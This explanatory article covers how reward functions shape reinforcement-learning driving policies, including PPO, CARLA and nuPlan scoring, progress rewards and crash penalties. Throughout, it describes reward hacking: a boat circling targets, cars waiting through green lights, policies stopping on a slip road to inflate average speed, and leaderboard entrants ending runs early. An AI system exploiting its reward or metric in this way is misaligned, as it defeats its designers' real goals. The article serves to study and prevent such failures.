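# Simple and elaborate reward functions in reinforcement learning for driving

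## How a reward function becomes driving behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to get high scores more often. In driving research, the program controls a car, nearly always a simulated one, and an engineer writes the rule that sets the score, called the *reward function*. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a network to copy recorded human drivers. Reinforcement learning has no driver to copy, so habits such as braking early or keeping close to the kerb must come from the reward and the simulated world.

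Engineers disagree about how much to include in a reward function. Some reward functions have one to three terms, typically for reaching the destination and not crashing. Others add many more, such as terms for lane position, speed and smoothness. The disagreement is partly about driving and partly about how the learning algorithm works.

### One car on one route

Suppose a car has to drive one kilometre through a town in a simulator that advances in steps of, say, a tenth of a second. At each step the simulator describes the *state*: the car's speed, the shape of the road and the positions of other vehicles. Often the car gets only the part of the state that its sensors could pick up; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) formalises both cases. The *policy*, usually a neural network, gives each available *action*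 a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses 91 actions, one for every combination of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function converts what happened into the *reward* for that step.

Suppose a car earns one point for every ten metres it drives along a one-kilometre route. One run is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*, which is 100 for a car that arrives. A *termination* rule ends the episode if the car collides with something. A car that crashes halfway keeps its 50 points but loses the chance to earn the other 50, even though no term in the reward penalises crashes. A car that crashes fifty metres from the destination loses the chance to earn only five.

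Training aims to maximise the average return over many episodes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write this average as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy, τ is one drive and G(τ) is that drive's return. A rare crash may barely lower the average. Suppose each drive is one kilometre long and earns 100 points if completed, or 50 if the car crashes halfway. A policy that crashes halfway through one drive in a hundred still averages 99.5 points, only half a percent below a perfect score, although a human driver who crashed every hundred kilometres would lose their licence.

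Most implementations also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1, and multiply a reward that lies k steps in the future by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a point earned ten seconds from now counts for 0.37 and one earned thirty seconds from now for 0.05. Points collected sooner are therefore worth more, which gives the car some incentive to hurry even if the reward function has no term for time. For this reason, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) leaves arrival time out of its reward. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm rather than part of the task, and use undiscounted sums when they judge a reward function.

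### How PPO changes the policy

Most of the driving experiments discussed here use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). PPO alternates between running copies of the current policy for a fixed number of steps and learning from the recorded experience. A value function predicts the return still to come from each state, and an action's *advantage* is the return that followed it minus that prediction. Suppose the value function predicts 40 more points from a spot behind a parked van, and an episode in which the car pulled out brought 46. The advantage is +6, so PPO makes pulling out more probable in that situation. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A), where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. This formula uses the usual limit of 0.2, so if pulling out had a probability of 0.10,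 raising it past 0.12 does not improve the objective until PPO collects fresh data. The limit matters because PPO reuses the same data for several rounds of adjustment. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

PPO divides its stored steps into *mini-batches*, averages the suggested change over each one, and adjusts the network once per mini-batch. Larger mini-batches give less noisy averages and let engineers spread data collection over many processors. But noise can help a policy escape a local optimum, a mediocre habit that every small change makes worse. Larger mini-batches can also mean fewer adjustments for the same amount of driving. When Jaeger and colleagues raised the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 steps, one reward function produced much better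 drivers while another produced cars that could barely drive. They hypothesise that the reduction in noise explains this result. Whatever the cause, changing the mini-batch size can reverse the ranking of two reward functions.

### Self-play

In most studies one car learns, and the traffic around it either replays recordings or follows fixed rules. The usual set of rules is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in which a car follows its lane and sets its acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

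Self-play replaces that traffic with the learner. One policy controls many or all of the cars in the scene, each car gets its own observation and reward, and all their experience updates one shared network. As the policy improves, so does the traffic, and merges or standoffs at narrow gaps arise without anyone scripting them. Self-play also produces data quickly, because every car is a learner. Distelzweig and colleagues ran 100 billion agent steps in about twenty hours on eight graphics processors, which at a tenth of a second per step is more than three hundred years of driving. However, the policy can come to depend on how its own copies drive. The same team found that their self-play policies collided far more often with IDM traffic than with their own copies.

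### The simulators and their scores

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns, weather, and simulated cameras and laser scanners. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use it. CARLA is slow, which limits how much experience a policy can gather. Jaeger and colleagues report that resetting a scene can take up to a minute.

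The CARLA Leaderboard's main metrics are Route Completion, the percentage of the route the car completes, and Driving Score, which is Route Completion multiplied by an infraction factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.50 for each pedestrian hit, 0.60 for each vehicle hit, and 0.70 for each red light run. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

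Under that formula, a car could score higher by stopping early. A car that hits four vehicles per route at even intervals scores 50 × 0.60² = 18 if it stops halfway and 100 × 0.60⁴ = 13 if it finishes. CARLA announced that entrants had worked this out and were ending their runs early, and it changed the formula in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the factor at 1 / (1 + Σcn), where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.70 for vehicles and 0.40 for red lights. The same car now scores 21 for stopping halfway and 26 for finishing. Jaeger and colleagues use version 2.0, so their scores are not comparable with those from version 2.1.

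nuPlan starts its scenes from real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test lasts 15 seconds, according to nuPlan's documentation, and comes in a non-reactive version, where other road users repeat the recording, and a reactive version, where IDM controls the vehicles. Both are closed-loop tests, meaning that the car's own actions change what happens next. The closed-loop score has two layers:

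score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the graded metrics)

The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making progress. The graded metrics are time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). A drive that scores zero on comfort but is otherwise perfect gets 14 of the 16 weighted points, or 87.5 out of 100. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives two of the thresholds. A car that makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress gets zero for the whole scene, so it can't score well by staying parked. Time to collision, the time until impact if everyone kept their current speed and heading, has to stay above 0.95 seconds.

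Distelzweig and colleagues show that lane following plus a collision check scores close to the top on Val14, the subset of 1,118 nuPlan scenes that most papers report. Val14 mostly tests routine driving, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy can negotiate with other drivers.

Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive are built for speed and take their scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which was recorded in six US cities. PufferDrive runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. BehaviorBench, a test suite that Distelzweig and colleagues built on PufferDrive, calculates its score by multiplying three yes-or-no outcomes (no at-fault collision, no driving off the road, goal reached) by a weighted sum of comfort, lane alignment and lane centring. It does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it cannot test how a policy responds to a red light.

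### Four ways in which rewards differ

"Simple" can refer to several properties of a reward function, and a reward can be simple in one and elaborate in another.

Reward functions differ most obviously in their number of terms. They also differ in whether those terms measure outcomes, such as arriving or crashing, or manner, such as keeping to the lane centre, which is advice about how to get a good outcome. Knox and colleagues state the textbook rule as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Some terms are hard to classify. A penalty for hard braking looks like advice on manner, but passengers also want comfort for its own sake.

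Feedback can be *sparse* or *dense*. With sparse feedback, such as a single reward at the destination, the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred actions led to the reward. Dense feedback gives a reward at every step, which makes this much easier.

Finally, designers can *sum the terms or combine them differently*. For example, a reward might give up to 1 point per step for progress and 0.5 for good lane position. If the designer adds these terms, a car that stands still in the middle of its lane earns 0.5 per step indefinitely, whereas if they are multiplied it earns nothing, because its progress is zero. Ending the episode when the car crashes is another way to combine terms, since the car loses whatever reward it could still have earned.

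Three reward functions show that these properties do not always occur together. Jaeger and colleagues used the reward from Roach, a 2021 CARLA policy, as the many-term reward in their comparison.

| Reward function | Terms | Mostly measures | Feedback | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Several | Manner: closeness to a desired speed, position and heading | Dense | Sum |
| CaRL | One source of reward, several penalty factors | Outcomes | Every step, with few hints | Product, plus termination |
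| Simple reward of Distelzweig and colleagues | Three | Outcomes | Sparse | Sum, plus termination |

CaRL and the three-term reward are both called "simple", but they differ in how often they give feedback and how they combine it. CaRL is not especially short with its penalty factors included.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward function provides no direct training signal for anything it omits. Suppose two cars drive the one-kilometre route in the same time, one braking gently and the other braking hard at every junction. If the reward counts only distance and crashes, both earn 100 points and PPO has no basis for favouring either. If braking hard saves a second, discounting gives it the higher return, and training pushes towards it. The omitted quality therefore drifts or moves in whichever direction increases the return from the included terms, rather than settling at an ordinary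 human level.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with a three-term reward that had no comfort term, and it scored 39 out of 100 for comfort on reactive Val14. PDM, a rule-based planner that considers comfort when choosing between candidate trajectories, scored 95. The learned policy made slightly more progress (92 against 90). The comfort gap is in the expected direction, but the two planners differ in many other ways, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of omitting a comfort term. Comfort has a weight of only 2/16 in the graded part of nuPlan's score, so it can account for at most 7 of the 25 points that separate the two overall scores.

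### A bad reward or a failure to optimise a good one

When a trained car drives badly, the fault may lie in the reward function or in the training. If the reward function scores the bad drive at least as highly as the good one, more training will only make the car drive badly more consistently. If it scores the good drive higher, the algorithm has failed to find that drive. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the actual drive with the return of the same drive with the fault edited out, which helps to distinguish the two cases. If the faulty drive has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole, whereas a higher return for the edited drive means that the reward function is sound on that point and the optimisation fell short.

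The same reward function can produce very different driving depending on the optimisation settings. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on Roach's reward with its original PPO settings and got a Driving Score of 22. When they raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and changed its schedule to match the settings researchers use for Atari games, leaving everything else alone, the score fell to 2. With the full set of Atari settings, it rose to 33.

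Failures of the reward and failures of the optimisation are hard to separate in practice, because the reward also affects how easy the optimisation is. A function that gives reward only at the destination ranks drives correctly, but an untrained car that never arrives gets zero every time, so PPO has no good action to reinforce. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour that should lead towards the goal but risks changing which drive ranks highest. A policy can also fail in a third way, by optimising a reasonable reward very well among copies of itself and then crashing into traffic that behaves differently.

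Published results often omit the return of the trained policy, which would help show whether crashes came from the reward or from the training. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with shaped rewards, and only three reported this return. The other five gave only measures such as collision rates, which cannot distinguish the two causes on their own.

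## Rewards for progress

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road, using one camera and forward speed as the reward. They presented this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. Designers have since tried other measures of progress, and the choice of measure affects where the car goes, how fast it drives, and whether it arrives.

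### Speed

Kendall and colleagues ended each episode when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. If every step lasts Δt seconds, a car moving at speed v covers v·Δt metres per step, so the sum of its speed rewards is proportional to the distance it drove before the episode ended. A car that accelerates into the verge after 30 metres therefore earns less than one that drives slowly along its lane for the full 250 metres.

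The car learned quickly. When it simply drove straight ahead at constant speed, it went 22.7 metres between interventions. After 35 training episodes, a policy that worked from raw pixels averaged 143 metres. A version that first compressed the camera image drove the whole road without help after 11 episodes, or 15 minutes of training. But the task was easy, at jogging pace and without traffic, and it needed little foresight. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward fifty steps ahead counted for only 0.005 of its undiscounted value. In effect, the car maximised the distance it would cover in the next few dozen steps, which is enough for lane keeping because a steering error soon takes the car out of its lane.

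A reward for speed doesn't depend on where the car is going, so a car circling a roundabout earns as much per second as one driving to the station at the same speed. Kendall and colleagues point out that their car might also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, and that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because interventions become rare.

A reward equal to speed has no upper limit, so designers often build one into the formula. Knox and colleagues list several examples. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward for urban driving includes min(v, 10 − v), with v in metres per second. This term peaks at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and is negative above 10 m/s, so it favours the same low speed on every road. Min and colleagues used (v − 40)/40 for speeds between 40 and 80 km/h, which rises from 0 per step at 40 km/h to 1 at 80 km/h.

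Other designers reward the car for driving close to a desired speed, which rules calculate from the traffic lights and obstacles ahead. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there earns the full reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained this way sometimes waited through the green light too, because the light would soon turn red again and bring more reward.

### Distance along the route

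To reward travel towards a destination, a designer can measure how much of the route is left. If L is the remaining length of the planned route, the reward for step t is

r = L(t−1) − L(t)

The intermediate values cancel when these rewards are added up, so the total is the remaining length at the start minus the remaining length at the end. A car that drives round the block to its starting point gets a total reward of zero, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The reward released with CARLA in 2017 had a term of this kind, worth one point per metre, alongside smaller terms for speed and infractions.

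The cancellation only works if the car loses as many points for a metre of lost ground as it gains for a metre of progress, and there are practical reasons to break that rule. For example, a car that misses its motorway exit and adds 800 metres to its remaining route receives −800 in a single step. A designer might worry that such spikes will disrupt training and replace all negative values with zero. The car then no longer loses points for missing the exit, so it can drive the 800 metres back round to the exit, collect 800 points, miss it again and repeat.

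Knox and colleagues describe this loop as a common loophole in reinforcement learning generally, but they found nothing so blatant in the published driving work they reviewed. They suspect designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward until it went away. If so, first attempts at a progress reward fail more often than the published work shows.

### Waypoints and the boat that went in circles

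Waypoints are markers placed along the route. The reward is r = b·n, where n is the number of markers the car reached during the step and b is the reward for each. This is simpler to compute than remaining distance, but the feedback is coarser because the car earns nothing between markers. Placement also matters, since a car that sensibly goes around a parked van may miss a marker in the blocked lane.

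A more serious problem arises if the car can collect the same marker twice. The standard example comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The game awards no points for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

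On a driving route with ten waypoints worth 10 points each, a car earns 100 points for completing the route. If the waypoints reset, a car that circles past three of them every thirty seconds earns 30 points per lap and has more than 100 points after four laps, or two minutes. The gap grows with the length of the episode. Raising the value of each waypoint does not help, because it raises the reward for circling by the same factor.

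The table compares the undiscounted rewards for finishing a one-kilometre route with those for driving one lap of a 400-metre block.

| Reward | Complete route | One lap, back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Speed × step length, in metres | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reduction in remaining distance, in metres | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten waypoints that reset, 10 points each | 100 | 10 for each one passed |
| Ten waypoints that count once, 10 points each | 100 | 10 for each new one, then 0 |
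| Share of the route completed | 1 | 0 |
| One point at the goal | 1 | 0 |

Only the speed reward and the resetting waypoints let a car earn reward indefinitely by driving in circles. The other rewards have a finite total, so the car gains nothing by repeating progress it has already been rewarded for. Jaeger and colleagues made this a design principle for CaRL, whose total route-completion reward cannot exceed 100 points.

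DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and notes that shaping rewards can do this unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward is the change in a quantity that depends only on the agent's current state, with the new value multiplied by the discount factor. The negative of the remaining distance is such a quantity, but the number of targets hit so far is not, because the boat can return to the same spot with a higher count.

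### The share of the route, and the car that stops halfway

Dividing the reduction in remaining distance by the length of the whole route gives the share completed in each step:

r = (L(t−1) − L(t)) / L(0)

When progress is rewarded as a share of the route, every completed trip earns exactly 1, whatever its length, so a fixed penalty carries the same weight on every trip. If the car instead earns a point per metre, a collision penalty of 100 cancels half the reward of a 200-metre trip but only a twentieth of the reward of a two-kilometre one. The drawback of using shares is that a metre on the short trip is worth ten times as much as a metre on the long one.

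Knox and colleagues found a problem with rewarding the fraction of a trip completed, which they had considered the obvious candidate for a progress term. They compare a ride service that always stops exactly halfway to the destination with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. The first earns 0.5 every time. The second earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5, so the reward function ranks the two services equally. Passengers would prefer the second service, and Knox and colleagues would themselves much rather have a ride cancelled than be left halfway to work.

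A reward for progress gives every metre the same value, although most of the benefit of a journey comes at its end. A car that completes every trip still gets the highest score, so this flaw matters when the car cannot do that. If there is a difficult junction halfway along the route, a car that drives up to it and stops earns half the available reward, even if the passenger would have preferred not to travel.

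Adding a bonus of 1 on arrival breaks the tie, because the first service still averages 0.5 while the second averages 1. But the designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and Knox and colleagues doubt that any fixed number is right. The value of being dropped off somewhere depends on what the passenger can do there. Someone going to a chemist for urgent medicine loses far more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have information about the purpose of the trip.

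### A single payment at the goal

The other extreme is to give no reward for partial progress, with r = 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. This reward ranks the two ride services correctly, and the car can't earn any of it by circling. It is hard to learn from, however, because an untrained car seldom arrives.

*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) reports that, in lane-following tests on unfamiliar CARLA routes, a policy trained on dense rewards reached the goal without a collision in 40% of episodes, while one trained on sparse rewards did so in 1%. The sparse-reward policy also collided more often, 23 times per kilometre against 10. In a third version, a network first learned from dense rewards how the simulated world behaves, and a new policy then used that knowledge while training on sparse rewards. This policy succeeded in about 50% of episodes, more than the one trained on dense rewards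 throughout. Evidently the sparse reward could support much better driving than the first policy learned from it.

Designers who reward only arrival often add a small penalty for each time step, so that arriving sooner scores higher. Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing junctions, as Knox and colleagues record it, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Without discounting, a car that crosses after 4 seconds scores 0.8, and one that takes 10 seconds longer scores 0.3. A crash at 4 seconds scores −10.2, which is 11 points worse than a successful crossing at that time. Crossing 10 seconds sooner therefore raises the average return as long as it adds less than about 4.5 percentage points to the risk of a crash.

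A reward function can even omit the reward for progress and keep only a penalty for time. LeTS-Drive, Cai and colleagues' system for driving through crowds, loses 0.1 points per step until it arrives, so arriving improves its return only by ending the penalties. A crash also ends them, so if the penalty for crashing were small, a car far from its destination could improve its return by crashing. LeTS-Drive avoids this because it loses at least 500 points for a collision, but 120 for sitting still for the full two minutes.

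### How discounting makes the car hurry

Discounting often makes a time penalty unnecessary. On the one-kilometre route, with one point per metre and ten steps per second, a car driving at 10 m/s earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps. At 5 m/s it earns half a point per step for 2,000 steps. Without discounting, both total 1,000 points. With γ = 0.99, the return measured from the start is about 100 for the faster car and about 50 for the slower one. Doubling the speed doubles the return, although the reward function contains no term for speed or time.

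This also encourages risk. If the same road had no end and the reward had no collision penalty, a crash would only end the episode. A car that never crashed at 10 m/s would have a return of 100. At 11 m/s its return would be 110 if it still never crashed, and would stay above 100 as long as it crashed less than about once every thousand steps, or hundred seconds. With a discount factor of 0.999, future rewards count for more, so a crash loses more of the return. The same increase in speed is then worthwhile only if the car crashes less than about once every seventeen minutes.

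Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, observe that lower discount factors encourage more short-sighted behaviour. They also find that designers of driving rewards rely heavily on trial and error, and that changing the parameters can produce substantially different driving. Designers can easily overlook the discount factor because it usually appears among the learning algorithm's settings.

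Discounting affects the other progress rewards too. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 points at the end of a hundred-second drive is worth 0.004 points at the start, so a distant goal gives the car almost no guidance in its first few decisions. Discounting also breaks the tie between the two ride services in favour of the worse one. On a one-kilometre trip at 10 m/s, the second half begins fifty seconds after the start and adds very little to the return, so the service that always stops halfway gets nearly twice the discounted return of the one that completes half its trips.

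### A reward with no progress term

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, left progress out entirely. Their reward has two parts, both of which are zero at best:

- Collision: min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle.
- Off-road: the distance to the road edge minus 1 while the car is on the road, limited to the range from −2 to 0. It reaches −2 when the car is a metre off the road.

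A car parked at least a metre from everything gets the maximum reward at every step. In reactive traffic, other drivers stop behind it or go around it, so it can keep earning that reward without moving. Jaeger and colleagues therefore conclude that the reward, used on its own, is unsuitable for reinforcement learning in such traffic.

Two things kept Lu and colleagues' car moving. Alongside reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate human drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and relied on imitation to supply ordinary driving habits. The traffic around the car also replayed recordings, so other vehicles did not brake for it and would hit it if it stopped in their path.

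The results roughly separate the two influences. Lu and colleagues measured how far each policy drove along the route compared with the human driver. With all the training data, imitation alone covered 99% of the distance, the combination covered 95%, and reinforcement learning alone covered 78%. Replayed traffic can therefore make a car drive even without imitation or a progress reward, though well short of the human distance. Although the car trained by reinforcement learning alone drove less far, it collided or left the road more often, in 6.7% of scenes, against 4.4% for imitation and 3.4% for the combination. In one scene it slowed down in a junction and was struck from behind.

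Lu and colleagues then added a progress reward to the combined method. A small reward made the car cover considerably more ground with little loss of safety, while a large one made its performance worse. The car therefore benefited from some direct reward for progress, even when it had human driving to imitate.

### Average speed in merging traffic

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) rewarded the progress of every vehicle on the road rather than that of one car, and the result was worse for some of them. In the simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A policy trained with PPO controls the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers' true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the vehicles, a *proxy*, or stand-in that is easier to measure.

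Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes on this reward. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room. It also raised the average commute time, because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

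A small example shows why rewarding average speed can favour stopping. Nine cars are on the motorway at 20 m/s and a tenth is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 17 m/s, the average speed is 17 m/s. If the tenth car stays put, the average is (9 × 20 + 0)/10 = 18 m/s. The stationary car lowers the average by only a tenth, however long it waits, whereas its commute time grows with every second. With nineteen cars on the motorway, it would lower the average by only a twentieth, and an even smaller slowdown from merging would make stopping the better choice.

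As the networks grew, the reward they earned jumped and performance on the true objective dropped abruptly, without a gradual decline that might have warned the designers. Pan and colleagues labelled 7 of 23 policies for this task as problematic, but they chose the range of network sizes and excluded ambiguous cases, so the proportion does not estimate how often such failures occur. The results show that a designer who tested only small networks could have approved the reward. The policy Pan and colleagues used as an example of acceptable behaviour had a single hidden layer of four units.

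Average speed is nevertheless a reasonable measure of ordinary traffic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let a model of human driving control all the cars and found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found the opposite in traffic that their learning policies helped to control. People do not normally park on a slip road to help the motorway flow, so data from human drivers would not reveal the loophole.

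Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the human model, both in its individual actions and in the situations it gets into. The penalty prevented the failure and still allowed shorter commutes than the human model's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the least favourable reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. Across five test environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Both methods require a reference driver, and their guarantees do not cover situations that this driver never encounters.

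## Penalties for crashes and violations

Rewarding progress encourages the car to drive, but also to take risks. Which risks are worth taking depends on how much reward the car loses by crashing. Designers set that loss by subtracting points when the car crashes, ending the episode, or both. The two methods affect the car differently, even though they look interchangeable.

### Subtracting points and ending the episode

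*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) penalizes collisions and leaving the road by subtracting points, without ending the episode. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. Ignoring discounting, a car that collides once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying put. If it collides twice, it scores −0.5, which is less.

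When an episode ends, the car loses the rewards it could still have earned, and the size of that loss changes as the car learns. If the car earns one point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, it loses about ten points early in training, when it would have crashed within ten steps anyway, and about 100 points once it can drive for several more minutes.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this loss a "hidden collision penalty". They trained a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track, where a separate controller backs the car away from the wall after each crash and driving resumes within seconds. Let G be the return from the moment driving resumes, and let recovery take τ steps. The delay reduces the return, measured from the moment of the crash, by (1 − γ^τ)·G. An algorithm that treats the crash as the end of the episode subtracts all of G. With γ = 0.99, 20 steps per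 second and a two-second recovery, the delay removes about a third of G, so the algorithm's penalty is about three times too large. The error grows as recovery gets faster. When Honda and colleagues penalised only the delay, and made a further change to stabilise learning, the car learned to drive substantially faster in simulation and on the real track.

Ending the episode is a fair model of a crash on the road, because a full-sized car that hits a wall at 50 km/h can't keep driving. But it only works as a penalty if the remaining rewards would have been positive. If the agent loses points at every step, ending the episode early prevents further losses. This may explain a robotics result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm has to reach a target without touching some pillars and loses points at every step for its distance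 from the target and for the time taken. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding 100% of the time. The researchers then let the episode continue after a collision and subtracted 0.2 for each step inside a pillar.

If the car earns points only for progress, ending the episode at a crash also cannot make the drive score worse than staying parked. The crashed car still has at least zero points, which is what a parked car gets. To lower the score further, the designer has to subtract points or scale down those already earned, as the multiplicative penalties in CaRL do.

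### How much each violation costs

The simplest penalty is a fixed number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this penalty is the same for a bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A fixed penalty also gives the car no reason to brake once a crash has become unavoidable.

Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with speed. The reward in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later version of LeTS-Drive, subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. That is 1,500 points at walking pace (1 m/s) and 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 m/s. However, this makes the expected return fall sharply near any obstacle, which is hard for a network to learn. To address this, the designers trained one prediction for collision penalties and another for everything else,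 then combined them.

A speed-dependent crash penalty still gives the same score to a car that narrowly misses a cyclist as to one that leaves two metres. Designers who want a safety margin often add a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. Delavari and colleagues also list a small bonus for every step without a collision, although a parked car would receive it too.

The car's behaviour in an emergency depends on the relative sizes of the penalties. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a collision loses 1 + v points, where v is the car's speed in m/s, and straying more than 3.5 metres from the lane loses at least 20. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and the car, travelling at 10 m/s, can either hit it or swerve far enough to incur the lane penalty. Hitting the lorry loses only 11 points, and both events end the episode, so the penalties favour the collision. They also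 favour rolling into something at 2 m/s, which loses 3 points, over standing still until the episode times out, which loses 10. This ordering is strange, though the reward also has terms for progress, which may outweigh these differences in practice.

*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a reward with the opposite order, in which a collision subtracts 200 points and being more than two metres off the planned path subtracts 1 point per step, plus a small amount for the distance. The designers chose these numbers so that the car would leave its lane when necessary to avoid a crash.

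### A crash halfway, compared with not driving

Knox and colleagues examined whether published reward functions for driving got the most basic comparisons right. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in driving, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily picked 10 of these to study closely. Only one of the 10 gave the complete reward function, discount factor, termination rules and step length, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. Eight teams also explained how they had chosen their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

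Knox and colleagues test a reward function by comparing its returns for a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, a collision appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the car that crashes.

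The calculation requires some assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route where a paper did not give a length, and it leaves out discounting. Including discounting would seldom make the failed reward functions pass, because the car collects its progress points before the crash penalty, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than the points. The ten papers all date from 2017 to 2020, so the result describes early practice in the field.

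In all nine rewards, a completed drive scores higher than a crash, so a car trained on a reward that fails the test should still finish safely when it can, rather than seek out crashes. The flaw matters when the car is unsure whether it can finish, because the reward would favor trying even if a crash were certain.

### The CARLA reward of 2017

One of the seven was the reward that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used to train the simulator's first reinforcement learning driver:

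r = 1000·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Each Δ is a change since the previous step. The letters stand for progress towards the goal in kilometres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage (c), and the share of the car that overlaps the pavement (s) or the oncoming lane (o). An episode ended when the car reached the goal, collided or ran out of time.

All other terms are small compared with the 1,000 points for progress along a one-kilometre route. Accelerating from rest to 60 km/h earns 3 points and braking to a stop loses them, which slightly discourages braking before an impact.

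A car loses 2 points for driving fully onto the pavement, as many as it gains from two metres of progress. Because the term measures the *change* in overlap, the car loses nothing more while it drives along the pavement, and it regains the 2 points when it returns to the road. The same applies to the oncoming lane, so without discounting, a car could overtake a whole queue of traffic on the wrong side with no net penalty.

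It is unclear how large the damage penalty is. Knox and colleagues take damage to run from 0 to 1, in which case wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, as much as the car earns for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give no range in their paper, which describes damage as the "cumulative impact" of collisions, so the raw numbers may have been much larger. But a car that leaves its lane and crashes halfway at 60 km/h gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for the lane, for a total of 501 before damage. Damage would have to exceed 25 million units to bring that total below the parked car's score of 0.

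A completed drive earns 1,003 points, so a car that crashes halfway loses about 500. Nearly all of that loss comes from the episode ending early, and almost none from the penalties in the reward formula.

In traffic in the town where it had trained, the car reached its destination in only 7% of trials. It went 0.42 km between collisions with static objects and 0.58 km between collisions with other cars. When the team re-ran the benchmark for CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), the distances fell to 0.20 and 0.24 km.

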